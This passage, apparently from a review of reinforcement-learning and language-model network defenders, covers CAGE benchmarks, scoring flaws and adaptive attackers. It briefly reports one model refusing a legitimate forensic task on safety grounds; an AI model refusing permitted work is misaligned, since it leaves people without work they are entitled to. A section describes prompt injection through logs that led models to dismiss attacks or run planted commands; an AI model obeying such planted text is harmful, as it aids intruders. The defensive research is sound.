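| Master and skills trained together | 85% | 3.4 | 5.8 | −256 |
| Learned master | 77% | 5.8 | 3.7 | −182 |
| Handwritten master rule | 81% | 6.1 | 2.2 | −130 |

The learned master made 87% fewer needless recoveries than the single policy and kept the same share of machines clean. Their returns were almost identical, even though the single policy caused 24 more unnecessary interruptions per run. Return alone can therefore be misleading, and so can the share of clean machines, since the defender with the highest share had the worst return.

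The handwritten rule beat the learned master on every measure in the table. That suggests the choice between investigating and recovering is simple enough for a person to write as a rule. When Singh and colleagues added traffic control, their rule became unstable and the learned master did better. However, the new rule was crude because it chose at random between investigating and controlling traffic when no machine showed signs of compromise.

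Better information also helped the defenders. CAGE 4 reports each alert only once, so a defender dealing with one machine can lose track of an alert on another. In a test with single policies, storing old alerts improved the reward by 12%. Adding evidence from malicious files improved it by a further 42%, and recording who had touched a decoy added 11%.

### Searching ahead before acting

The defenders described so far choose each action directly from an observation. A defender can instead use tree search, which simulates possible futures before each decision, much as a chess program does. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler built such a defender for CAGE 2.

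At each step, their program keeps a set of guesses about the hidden state, like those in Le and Stadler's method. It picks a guess, tries a sequence of actions in the simulator and records the return. It repeats this until its time runs out, then takes the action that led to the best average return. To decide which action to simulate next, it picks the one with the highest value of:

average return + c√(ln N / n)

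N is the number of simulations run so far from this point, n is the number that began with a given action, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose 10 simulations began with restoring a server and averaged −12, while 2 began with waiting and averaged −13. With c at 2, restoring scores −11.0 and waiting scores −10.8. The program tries waiting next, because two simulations are too few to rule it out.

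The program also uses a causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables in the simulator affect which others. The graph lets it skip actions that can't help, such as starting a decoy that is already running or restoring a machine that is probably clean. This cut the size of the search tree by 90–95%. Against B-line over 100 steps, the results were:

| Defender | Training | Time per decision | Average return |
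|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni's trained policy | 2,000 minutes | 0.0001 seconds | −13.7 |
| Causal search | None | 0.05 seconds | −25.1 |
| Causal search | None | 1 second | −17.4 |
| Causal search | None | 15 seconds | −13.0 |
| Search without the causal graph | None | 15 seconds | −30.9 |

Fifteen seconds is fast enough against most human intruders, since even the fastest in ReliaQuest's report needed up to 4 minutes to move laterally. It would be far too slow for CAGE 4, where an entry has three hours to complete 50,000 steps, or about 0.2 seconds per step for the simulator and all five defenders.

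Hammar and colleagues report that the search scored −13.3 on the randomised layouts where CardiffUni's policy failed, but the average and spread match those on the original layout to two decimal places, so the search may not have faced a real change. It also needs a simulator of the network it defends. If a company adds a server, it doesn't have to retrain a policy, but someone still has to update the simulator.

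ACDZero (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a defender for CAGE 4, avoids the delay by searching only during training. It combines a graph policy with a learned model that predicts how the network will respond to each action. Before every action in training, the program runs 16 simulations in this model, and the policy learns to choose the actions explored most. After training, the defender uses the policy alone and can act almost immediately.

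Li and colleagues' method had an average return of −150, compared with −194 for King and colleagues' graph method without search. This is a 22.5% reduction in losses relative to the earlier method, although Li and colleagues report it as a 29.2% improvement. The share of recoveries performed on infected machines rose from 61% to 71%. Each training step took 2.5 times as much computation, but training needed a quarter fewer runs, so total training computation nearly doubled.

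Ordinary PPO with a fixed-length list scored −597 in the same tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to the list, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Singh and colleagues' single policy also used a fixed-length list and scored −180 on the same challenge, although differences in set-up make scores from separate papers hard to compare. Their list included remembered alerts and evidence from malicious files, so PPO may have done poorly as much because it lacked this information as because it lacked a graph.

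## What can language models add to network defence?

A policy trained in a simulator learns only from what happens there, and is never told what a domain controller is for. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, some of it about computer security, so they might be able to defend a network without practising on it first. Researchers have tried them both as defenders and as advisers that help train a much smaller policy.

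### A weak start on CAGE 4

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) let language models play some or all of the five defenders in CAGE 4, the simulated military base. At each step, a program turned the defender's observation into a short text about the mission phase, the defender's last action, messages from other defenders and any suspicious activity. The prompt cast the model as a cybersecurity expert, defined the actions and included sample answers, but left out the scoring rules and the fact that the network was simulated. The model replied with an action and a reason. If the program couldn't read the reply, the defender did nothing.

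Castro and colleagues also designed a code for the 8-bit messages that CAGE 4 allows. The first five bits show which defenders' zones an attack has come from, the next two show the worst compromise in the sender's own zones, and the last shows whether the sender is busy. For example, 00001100 means the sender has seen an attack from the fifth defender's zones, has an intruder with ordinary user access in its own zones, and is free to act.

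Five defenders running GPT-4o-mini averaged a return of −2,547 against a range of scripted attackers, compared with −493 for five graph-based policies trained with PPO. The language models also took one to two seconds per decision, 104 times as long as the trained policies. In mixed teams, a language model defended the headquarters and trained policies defended the other four zones. Of the four language models used to defend the headquarters, o3-mini scored best and was the slowest.

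The models sometimes misread which defender had sent a message or what an action meant. Before the prompt defined "remove", one model assumed this action disconnected the machine. The models also avoided restoring machines, possibly because the prompt warned that this would interrupt users. Against one attacker, the GPT-4o-mini team did worse than no defence.

The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage, because the trained policies had been trained using the scoring rule and the language models were not given it. The prompt may also have lowered their scores. In an earlier test, GPT-4o-mini scored −2,888 with plain instructions and −3,810 with an expert role, the style used in the main tests. Each setting had only two runs, and much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

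### A thousand machines without retraining

Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, got far better results on Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They split the defender in two. A planner chooses which subnet to defend for the next five steps, and an executor decides at each step whether to place a decoy there, isolate a machine or do nothing. They trained a pair of PPO policies separately for each network size, then replaced one or both with language models that had no training on the task. The table gives the percentage of steps in which the attacker moved to another machine:

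| Planner and executor | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO for both | 5.32 | 14.88 | 17.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B plans, PPO executes | 7.15 | 11.95 | 11.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B for both | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Trendyol-70B for both | 1.30 | 8.70 | 14.45 |

Most of the benefit came from letting the language model choose the actions as well as the subnet. On the largest network, three quite different models had identical scores as planners, which suggests that they chose much the same subnets or that the choice hardly mattered. Trendyol-70B did badly on that network despite its specialist training in cybersecurity.

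These figures don't measure how much the defence disrupts the network. A defender that isolated every machine would stop nearly all lateral movement, but Doppalapudi and colleagues don't report how many clean machines their defenders isolated. They also used a scripted attacker and a single random seed, and didn't compare the language models with a graph-based policy, which might have performed better on the larger networks than ordinary PPO.

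### Defending real software

A language model can also type commands on a real machine instead of choosing from a short list of actions, which lets it take on more of a security team's work. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a notice from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists hardening systems and investigating threats alongside automated response.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 defend networks of virtual machines against an attacker running the same model. When nobody defended a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of its 30 flags (files that stand for stolen data). It captured none when one defender had administrator access to every machine, but that defender had set firewall rules that made every server unreachable, so nobody else could have used the network either.

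The results were different in two harder scenarios. In one, on a company network, the defender changed every domain password but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and read the new passwords from the defender's commands in the logs. The attacker still took over the domain, but took 12 hours instead of 4 and compromised 6 machines instead of 11.

In the other scenario, which had two linked organisations, the defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes, blocked it within another 16 and lost no machines. The defender had a 30-minute head start and all the administrator passwords. A smaller model, alias2-mini, also lost no machines there, even though it put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls. The scenario's existing security probably explains much of this success, and each result comes from a single run.

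### Cleaning up after an intrusion

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of recent models. The researchers attacked ten cloud machines, then gave 23 models copies of the disks and the alerts from a security product. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions had triggered an alert. The models had to work out what had happened and write a plan to repair the damage. Three of the 23, including the highest-scoring model, also marked the reports against 280 checkpoints.

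Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. Opus 4.7's average covers only nine of the ten machines because it refused to work on the other on safety grounds. Models often proposed the obvious first fix, such as deleting a malicious file, but left out replacing stolen passwords. They averaged 58.8% at detecting the mechanisms that let an intruder return, which matter most when the intruder is patient. This was still far better than a conventional scanner's 2.1%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

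False alarms remain a problem. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent from Amazon Web Services recognised 97.1% of real incidents and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 alerts were real, an agent with those rates would confirm 97 of them and about 2,600 false alarms.

### Language models and trained policies compared

Trained policies decide much faster than language models. CardiffUni's policy takes about 0.0001 seconds per decision in CAGE 2. A delay of a second or two would still be short enough against most intruders, but careful planning takes longer. The model in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) takes about 20 minutes to plan five actions, while the fastest intruders in ReliaQuest's report took data out within 6 minutes.

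After the expense of training, a small policy costs almost nothing to run. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' hour-long tests, one Opus 4.6 defender with access to every machine cost between $1.31 and $2.81, which would come to roughly $11,000 to $25,000 a year if it ran continuously. Running a separate defender on each of 30 machines cost $63 an hour, which would come to more than half a million dollars a year.

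Language models adapt more easily than graph-based policies, which can handle new networks but only with the kinds of alerts and actions they trained on. The same Llama model defended networks of 15 and 1,010 machines, and Opus 4.6 repaired an expired security certificate, which no simulator would have included in its list of actions.

A language model can give a reason for each action, which is how Castro and colleagues discovered that their model had misread messages. However, the reason is also text generated by the model, and may not be what led to the choice. Language models are also less consistent than trained policies, which always assign the same probabilities to the same observation. A language model's behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt, and the model may refuse the task.

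### When the attacker writes the evidence

Logs contain text that outsiders choose, such as the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. Unlike a policy that receives 52 bits, a language model that reads the logs may treat this text as instructions, a problem known as prompt injection.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested planted text on GPT-4o-mini acting as a security analyst. The text led the model to dismiss or play down 26.6% of attacks on average. Marking log fields as untrusted and restricting the model to fixed answers cut this to 11.8%.

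The danger is greater if the model can run commands. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models whose job was to fix faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tried to run a planted command, while Llama-3.3-70B did so in 86.2% of trials. When the prompt told the models to report faults without fixing them, the rate fell to zero or near zero for most of them, but Llama still tried in 30% of trials. Security filters that checked the logs caught at most one of the 32 attacks.

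Llama-3.3-70B was also the best defender in Doppalapudi and colleagues' tests. It was less exposed there because it read summaries from a detector and had only three possible actions. Designers can build in similar limits. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends separating the text that outsiders supply from the fields that the cloud provider generates, then shortening the outsiders' text and marking it as data. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a system that turns the model's advice into a command from an approved list. Shah recommends giving agents as few privileges as possible and requiring a person's approval for any change. Even with an approved list, an attacker might trick the defender into isolating a healthy server.

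### Language models as trainers

A designer can avoid both the delay and the planted text by using the language model only during training, so that the finished defender is an ordinary small policy.

One option is to have the model write the rewards. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 an expert's reward table for a 15-machine network and asked for a more proactive defender. The expert had charged 20 points for each decoy. Sonnet's first version paid the defender 20 points instead, and after a further request it charged 5. Sonnet also rewrote the penalties for the attacker's progress to suit a "stealthy" or an "aggressive" attacker. The table shows how many steps passed before the attacker first did serious damage, a figure that 95% of runs exceeded:

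| Rewards for the defender's actions | Original penalties | "Stealthy" penalties | "Aggressive" penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Sonnet's first version | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Sonnet's second version | 11 | 18 | 15 |

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest switching between policies to suit the attacker, but the attacker followed the same script in every test, and only the penalties changed. The results therefore favour one combination, Sonnet's second version with the "stealthy" penalties, against one attacker. Even this result is uncertain, because each figure depends on the worst two or three of 50 runs.

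A language model can also give advice on difficult situations during training. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy with PPO as usual on the first two CAGE challenges, while a program collects situations in which the attacker has just spread to a new machine. After every tenth batch, the program sends up to 20 of these situations to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which recommends an action for each machine. If the policy later takes that action in a similar situation, it earns a bonus of 0.01 points, with smaller bonuses for related actions. A full run of 300,000 steps needs only about 13 requests.

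The advice mainly sped up learning. These are the average returns on CAGE 2:

| Attacker and training steps | PPO | PPO with advice |
|---|---|---|
| B-line, 100,000 | −89.7 | −61.3 |
| B-line, 300,000 | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| Meander, 100,000 | −139.9 | −98.8 |
| Meander, 300,000 | −30.4 | −28.6 |

CardiffUni's winning entry still scored better against both attackers. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from Gemini. When Gemini's output omitted a newly compromised machine, a fixed rule gave the full bonus for restoring it. Martinez and colleagues didn't test that rule alone.

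Distillation goes further and trains the small policy to copy the language model. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a cybersecurity model with 8 billion adjustable weights as the teacher and a policy with 64,910 as the student. In a modified CAGE 2, the teacher chose every action for 240 runs, and the program adjusted the student to reduce this loss:

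L = −log π(teacher's action | state)

Here π is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action. The loss is 2.3 if that probability is 10% and 0.1 if it is 90%, regardless of the environment's rewards, so the student lowers its loss by agreeing with the teacher.

The student performed about as well as its teacher. Ordinary PPO never stayed ahead of it on average, even after 50,000 runs. Tholl and colleagues then tried seven ways to let the student keep learning from rewards, but none consistently beat the teacher. They suggest the rewards favour a different strategy from the teacher's.

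Repeating the process on networks of 4 to 12 machines worked reasonably well in most cases, though PPO overtook the student on the 7-machine network and caught up with it on several others. The student can also inherit the teacher's mistakes. Each network needed its own round of distillation, so the small policy loses the language model's main advantage, the ability to move to a new network without retraining.

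## What do the benchmark scores measure?

King and colleagues' graph policy came fifth of 14 entries in CAGE 4, the simulated military base, and was the best entry without handwritten rules. Its average return over 100 runs was −193.68. The winner scored −113.81 and the runner-up −118.46. The organisers thought the other learned entries did badly mainly because they couldn't adapt to a network that changed in every run.

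Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) note in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that none of the top four teams released its code or a trained policy, so outsiders can't run their defenders. The winning team did describe how its entry remembered alerts. The entry flagged the machine named in an alert and kept the flag until a defender restored the machine or removed its malicious programs.

All of these entries were far better than no defence. In Rice and colleagues' tests, defenders that did nothing lost 6,593 points per run. The winner avoided 98% of that loss and the graph policy 97%. The ranking depends on fairly small differences, so a team needs to know what those last hundred or so points consist of.

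### What a shared simulator made possible

Researchers can't train a defender by letting intruders attack a working network, so they use simulators, but scores from different simulators are hard to compare. The CAGE organisers gave all entrants the same simulator, attackers and scoring rule, which let Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) compare the CAGE 2 entries directly. They sorted the entries into single policies, policies with a controller, ensembles and methods that didn't use deep reinforcement learning.

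CAGE 4 also gave researchers a way to test teams of learned defenders against an attacker. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that such teams are costly to develop and that researchers had few ways to test them. CAGE 4's random networks exposed a weakness that would not have appeared on a fixed network. TTCP (2024) also asked entrants to describe their failed approaches, which researchers seldom publish.

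The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Call for Submissions* says the challenge is meant to support practical demonstrations of autonomous defence. A better score should therefore mean a better defence. The simulator's code is public, so Rice and colleagues could check whether it does.

### How much of a score is luck?

They re-ran the two entries that other researchers most often use for comparison, the graph policy and Singh and colleagues' defence. In the latter, a handwritten rule chooses among learned skills. Singh and colleagues published it after the competition, where its score would have come third.

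| Policy | Published score | Average of four sets of 100 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph policy | −193.68 | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| Skill-based policy | −129.53 | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

The published scores are therefore genuine, but a score from a single set of 100 runs is imprecise. A trained policy gives each action a probability, then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. The official evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate the networks, but not the ones that pick the defenders' actions. For the graph policy, this random choice of actions accounted for 88.9% of the variation between runs, and differences between the networks accounted for the rest.

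The standard error of a 100-run average, which is the typical distance between that average and the policy's true one, was about 6.3 points. When two such averages are compared, their errors combine:

√(6.3² + 6.3²) ≈ 8.9 points

First and second place were 4.65 points apart. If the leading entries' scores varied as much as the graph policy's, two copies of the same entry would differ by at least that much about 60% of the time. Each entry would need roughly 1,400 runs before a 4.65-point gap was unlikely to be luck. The leading entries' scores may vary less, but nobody can measure this without their code.

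CAGE 2 used 1,000 runs in each setting and reported a confidence interval with every total. CAGE 4's runs are at least five times as long and involve five defenders, so 1,000 of them would take much more computing time. The gap between the graph policy and the skill-based policy is about 51 points on matched runs, which is too large to be due to chance.

### A charge missing from the published rules

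Most of that gap comes from a one-point penalty that the simulator applies whenever a defender orders a restoration. The penalty tables in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* don't include it, so entrants could easily have missed it.

In the main set of 100 runs, the graph policy scored −187 and ordered about 77 restorations per run. The penalty for these restorations made up 41.4% of its loss. The skill-based policy scored −136 and ordered about 37 restorations per run, and the penalty made up 27.3% of its loss. The difference in penalties accounts for 40 points of the 51-point gap between the scores, but it doesn't explain why the graph policy restores machines more often.

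A penalty for restoring a machine is reasonable, because the machine is out of use during the restoration, and CAGE 2 had one too. But leaving the penalty out of the tables affects entrants unequally, because a learning program receives it during training and can adapt to it, while a person writing rules from the tables wouldn't know it exists. Singh and colleagues did know, since their paper mentions a penalty for actions such as restoring a machine.

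### Orders to a busy defender

The penalty causes more trouble because actions in CAGE 4 take time. Restoring a machine takes five steps, removing malicious programs takes three, and analysing a machine or setting up a decoy takes two. Under TTCP's instructions, agents "must wait until their action is completed" before starting another. If a defender receives a new order while it is still working, the simulator ignores the order without reporting an error, but still deducts a point if the order was for a restoration.

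Suppose two defenders each find an intruder on a server. The first orders a restoration at step 1 and waits until it finishes at step 5. The second gives the same order at every step from 1 to 5. Each server is restored once, over the same five steps, but the first defender loses 1 point and the second loses 5. Over 50 such restorations, the second defender would have the same effect on the network as the first but lose 200 more points, which is more than the graph policy's entire loss.

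A defender can easily make this mistake, because the standard observation doesn't show whether it is busy. Both audited policies avoid it with extra code that checks for this. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check in the skill-based policy, its score fell from −136 to −282, although in all 100 runs every action that took effect was the same as before. The graph policy's score fell from −187 to −287, and the gap between the two policies shrank from 51 points to less than 5.

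The fault can also make a helpful supervisor look harmful. Rice and colleagues wrote a program that could see which machines were really compromised and ordered the graph policy's defenders to restore them. It stood in for a human supervisor with perfect information:

| Set-up | Supervisor's orders per run | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Graph policy alone | 0 | −187 |
| Supervisor gives orders at any time | 402 | −520 |
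| Supervisor waits until the defender is free | 74 | −193 |

In the first two rows, the defence with perfect information scored almost three times worse because it was penalised for orders that the simulator ignored. The two supervised versions carried out exactly the same actions in every run, and these penalties account for the whole 327-point difference between them. When the supervisor waited, it had no detectable effect on the score.

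The result was similar for a supervisor that left at least 32 steps between orders to the same defender. It appeared to lower the graph policy's score by 13 points when it ignored whether the defender was busy, and to raise the score by 12.5 points when it waited for the defender to be free. Each effect is near the limit of what 100 runs can detect, but the 25-point difference between them is clear.

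Rice and colleagues had made the same mistake for the first month, when their test program didn't check whether defenders were busy. After they corrected this, three of their conclusions about supervision weakened or no longer held, including one that decoys made supervision less effective.

The fault also affected the language models that Castro and colleagues tested on CAGE 4. Their input showed that an action was in progress, but the prompt gave them no option to wait. In 101 of the 499 decisions recorded in one run, the model ordered an analysis while it was still setting up a decoy. This probably explains little of the models' poor score, because ignored analyses carry no penalty and the models seldom restored machines.

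### Training the same policy again

A score also describes one trained policy, and the same training procedure can produce a much better or worse one. Rice and colleagues retrained the graph policy from three random starting points, after fixing some faults in the released training program. The released program started every training run from the same network layout and used only 5 of the 25 runs it simulated for each update.

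After 2,000 updates, the three new policies averaged −317, −219 and −190. Only the last matched the released policy's −191. Two of the three were still improving when training ended, so part of the difference may come from how fast they learned. The released files don't record how long the original policy trained, or whether its designers picked it from several attempts.

This makes small improvements hard to interpret. Li and colleagues reported a score of −150 for their defender that searches ahead during training, compared with −194 for the graph policy. The 44-point difference is too large to come from random actions alone. But it is much smaller than the 127-point gap between the best and worst retrained graph policies, so it could come from a lucky training run. To rule that out, a team would have to train several copies with each method and compare the groups.

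Stopping training early can even reverse a comparison. Rice and colleagues also trained versions of the graph policy without the check for busy defenders, using four starting points. After 100 updates, the version without the check was ahead in all four, by 454 to 1,654 points. From 200 updates on, it was behind in all four, even with the check switched back on for the evaluation.

### What a score leaves out

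A total score doesn't show whether the attacker or the defenders caused the damage. During a mission, a loss of 100 points in the operational zone could mean that the attacker caused ten disruptions, or that the defenders' own restorations kept people from working on ten occasions. The commander of a real base would respond very differently in each case.

The leaderboard receives only the average score. The evaluation script saves the actions that took effect and the total for each run, but not the reward at each step or which machines the attacker really held. The simulator has a function that should break the reward down by machine, but it fails with an error.

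The score is also a poor measure of how long an intruder stays. An intruder could spend 400 steps copying files without lowering the defenders' score, as long as it disrupted nothing and no user connected to a compromised service. Singh and colleagues' code includes a measure of time to recovery, but it is off by default and can crash the program when enabled.

The total also does not show how many restorations were needless. Rice and colleagues recorded the true state and found an intruder on the machine in 45.6% of the graph policy's restorations. The other restorations, about 42 per run, wiped machines that had no intruder. The policy still did much better than choosing at random, because the intruder held an average of only 18.9% of the machines that the defenders could restore over the run.

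The percentage of correct restorations depends heavily on what counts as correct. If a restoration counts whenever there has been an alert about the machine since it was last restored, the graph policy's figure rises from 45.6% to 71.6%, although some of those alerts were false. Li and colleagues reported that their method raised the share of restorations on infected machines from 61% to 71%, but didn't say how they decided which restorations were correct. That 10-point improvement is smaller than the 26-point difference the definition makes to the graph policy's figure.

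### Eleven common pitfalls

Similar problems affect more than one benchmark. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to security. They narrowed an initial 1,603 papers to 363 by keeping those from leading conferences and journals, or with more than ten citations a year, and then screened the 363 for topic, language and length.

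Two reviewers separately checked each paper for 11 pitfalls in modelling the task, training the program, evaluating it or planning its deployment. They rated each pitfall as present, partly present or absent, and agreed 81.5% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion and chose the milder rating when the evidence was ambiguous.

Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8, including partial cases. The most common, in 71.2% of papers, concerned convergence, or whether the policy had settled by the end of training. Two of the three retrained graph policies had the same problem. The least common pitfall, in 28.8%, concerned underlying assumptions.

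In 59% of the papers, some part of the task was unclear, such as what the program could observe or how the reward worked. The missing restoration penalty in CAGE 4 is an example. About 35% had errors in the model itself, such as a state that left out information needed to predict what would happen next. A badly chosen reward is also a modelling error. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a network defender that scores well by locking every account.

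They also ran experiments on disguising malware, finding flaws in websites and defending networks. For network defence, they used MiniCAGE, which replicates and extends the CAGE 2 task. They varied the training procedure and the assumptions about deployment to show how each could make a defender perform worse.

Only 7 of the 66 papers were about network defence, so the average of 5.8 describes security research in general more than it describes network defence. McFadden and colleagues also excluded research on teams of learning agents, so their figures don't cover the CAGE 4 defenders.

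### What a published score should come with

Rice and colleagues examined the CAGE 4 leaderboard and the comparison tables in four papers from 2026. None gave enough information to show that its scores were comparable. The papers included Li and colleagues' study, Trident, which searches for attackers that beat learned defenders, and HC-MARL, which arranges policies in several levels. Rice and colleagues recommend five disclosures:

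| What to disclose | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact policy and code version, and whether the policy is the released one or a retrained copy | Trident's retrained graph policy scored −202, too close to the released policy's score to tell a real difference from luck |
| How the policy picks actions, the random seeds, the number of runs and what the reported spread describes | The graph policy scored −187 when it picked actions at random by their probabilities, but −552 when it always took the most probable one |
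| What is being scored, by what rule and in which scenario | HC-MARL used seven defenders and compared its score with those of teams of five |
| Which attacker the defenders faced | A more damaging attacker cost the graph policy six times as many points |
| Whether action counts include ignored orders, and how many restorations the defenders ordered and completed | HC-MARL reported more than 230 restorations per run, whose charges alone would exceed its reported loss of 146 points |

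HC-MARL's figures could still be correct if its reward left out the penalty for restorations, or if the scored runs had fewer restorations than the runs in its table of actions. Rice and colleagues had not asked HC-MARL's authors whether either was the case.

Researchers use the ± sign for different kinds of spread. Trident's ±1.42 for the graph policy is the variation between three averages, each over 500 runs. Li and colleagues' ±21 for the same policy is the variation between single runs, but Rice and colleagues measured a spread of between 49 and 83 for the released version. A reader who took the signs to mean the same thing would think Trident's result was far more consistent than it is.

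Rice and colleagues also propose changes to the benchmark. The simulator should reject orders to busy defenders, show defenders when they are busy and penalise only the restorations it accepts. The penalty tables should list this penalty. The evaluation script should fix the random numbers behind the defenders' actions and save the reward and the true state at every step.

The organisers set aside more than five weeks in 2024 for finding bugs, then froze the simulator's code as far as possible so that entrants could train on a constant environment. When someone reported a related problem with the restoration penalty, the maintainers said they would probably leave the code alone, because a change would make later entries impossible to compare with earlier ones. A separately numbered version could fix the faults and keep the old scores usable, but researchers would have to rerun every defender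 on it to compare them there.

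## How do learned defenders fare against attackers that adapt?

Even a flawless benchmark would only measure how a defender does against the attackers in it, and the CAGE attackers follow scripts. A defender can score perfectly against a script and still be easy to beat. In the earlier example, a company has two routes to guard, one to a database worth 10 points and one to a mail server worth 4. If the simulated intruder always heads for the database, a learning defender soon inspects that route every time and loses nothing. A real intruder who notices this can take the mail server's 4 points every time.

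This happens because training adjusts the policy only for situations the defender encounters. If the script never attacks the mail server, the defender never earns a reward for guarding it. The policy then overfits to the script, much like Mindrake's B-line specialist, which did far worse against Meander.

Exploitability measures how much an opponent could gain from such a weakness. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, define it for a pair of strategies. Each side's possible gain is:

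payoff from its best reply − payoff from its present strategy

The exploitability is the larger of the two gains, and it is zero at an equilibrium. In the example, the scripted intruder gets nothing but could get 4 points by switching, while the defender already loses nothing and can't do better, so the exploitability is 4.

### Tests with stronger attackers

Rice and colleagues ran the two main CAGE 4 defenders against an attacker that concentrates on damage. It has the same actions as the standard attacker but spends more of its time on the harmful ones. The average scores over 100 runs were:

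| Defender | Standard attacker | Damage-focused attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Graph policy | −187 | −1,116 |
| Skill-based policy | −136 | −843 |

This sixfold rise reflects a more damaging attack as well as a weaker defence, because almost any defender would lose more points to an attacker that does damage more often. The scores don't show how many fewer points a defender trained against this attacker would have lost. The attacker is also a handwritten script that doesn't learn, so the test is better evidence about unfamiliar attackers than about adaptive ones.

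Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, trained an attacker against four CAGE 4 defenders and cut their performance by 628% on average.

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) separated the effect of a stronger attacker from the effect of new attacks. They used PPO to train attackers against two CAGE 2 defenders, the winning CardiffUni entry and King and colleagues' graph policy. Some attackers had only the original actions, while others could also flood a machine's services and use an exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%.

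An attacker trained on the usual CAGE 2 reward gets little guidance on how to reach the operational server. Potteiger and colleagues therefore also used a behaviour tree, a diagram that splits a task into stages and tracks whether each is running, has succeeded or has failed. The attacker earned points for progress through the stages. The table gives the percentage of steps in which each attacker disrupted the operational server:

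| Attacker | CardiffUni, original actions | Graph policy, original actions | CardiffUni, new actions | Graph policy, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-line and Meander scripts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned from the CAGE 2 reward | 3 | 0 | 24 | 15 |
| Learned with the behaviour tree | 66 | 0 | 67 | 63 |

The first column is the clearest evidence here of overfitting to scripts. Neither script disrupted the server, but a trained attacker with the same available actions disrupted it in two out of every three steps. These attackers found no such weakness in the graph policy under the original rules.

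### Why taking turns isn't enough

An obvious remedy is to train a new defender against the stronger attacker, then a new attacker against that defender, and so on. In the two-server game, this never settles:

1. The attacker goes for the database, so the defender learns to inspect the database route.
2. The attacker learns to go for the mail server.
3. The defender learns to inspect the mail route.
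4. The attacker learns to go for the database again, and the cycle restarts.

When a defender and an attacker take turns training against each other, each new policy is the best reply to the opponent's latest policy, but the opponent's next policy beats it. More training doesn't help, because each side forgets what it learned two steps earlier.

If the company keeps all the defenders from this cycle and picks one at random each day, it inspects each route half the time. It then loses 5 points on average to an attacker who goes for the database, which is better than losing 10 but still well above the equilibrium loss of 20/7, or about 2.9.

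In fictitious play, each side responds to the average of its opponent's past choices rather than to the latest one. If both sides begin with the database, the defender keeps inspecting that route for a while after the attacker switches, because the attacker's record still includes the first attack. The defender moves to the mail route only once database attacks make up less than 2/7 of that record. The attacker returns to the database only once the defender has inspected that route less than 5/7 of the time.

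Both players' choices still swing back and forth, but their averages settle. After 100 rounds, the defender has inspected the database route 73% of the time and the attacker has attacked it 38% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, the figures are 74% and 29%, close to the equilibrium's 71% and 29%. A defender who inspects the database route at random 74% of the time loses at most 2.96 points on average.

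In Hammar and Stadler's version for stopping thresholds, the program keeps every set of thresholds that the attacker or defender has learned and trains each side against a random draw from the other's collection. It stops when the two sides' mixtures of thresholds are close enough to an equilibrium.

### Learning at the same time

Self-play trains a policy against copies or earlier versions of itself. In most network games the two sides have different actions, so researchers instead train an attacker and a defender against each other.

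Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, set a reinforcement-learning attacker against a reinforcement-learning defender on one simulated machine with 10 to 15 network ports, a few of them vulnerable. The attacker had to send at least 300 requests to a vulnerable port, hidden among ordinary traffic. The defender could limit traffic, close ports or set traps, and lost points for blocking ordinary users.

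The defender soon dominated, and in the standard set-up the attacker almost never won. This could mean the defence was strong or the attacker had learned badly. The attacker received its main reward only after a long series of requests, and Shahid and colleagues found that requiring more requests slowed its learning. Testing the defender against a separately trained attacker would help distinguish the two explanations.

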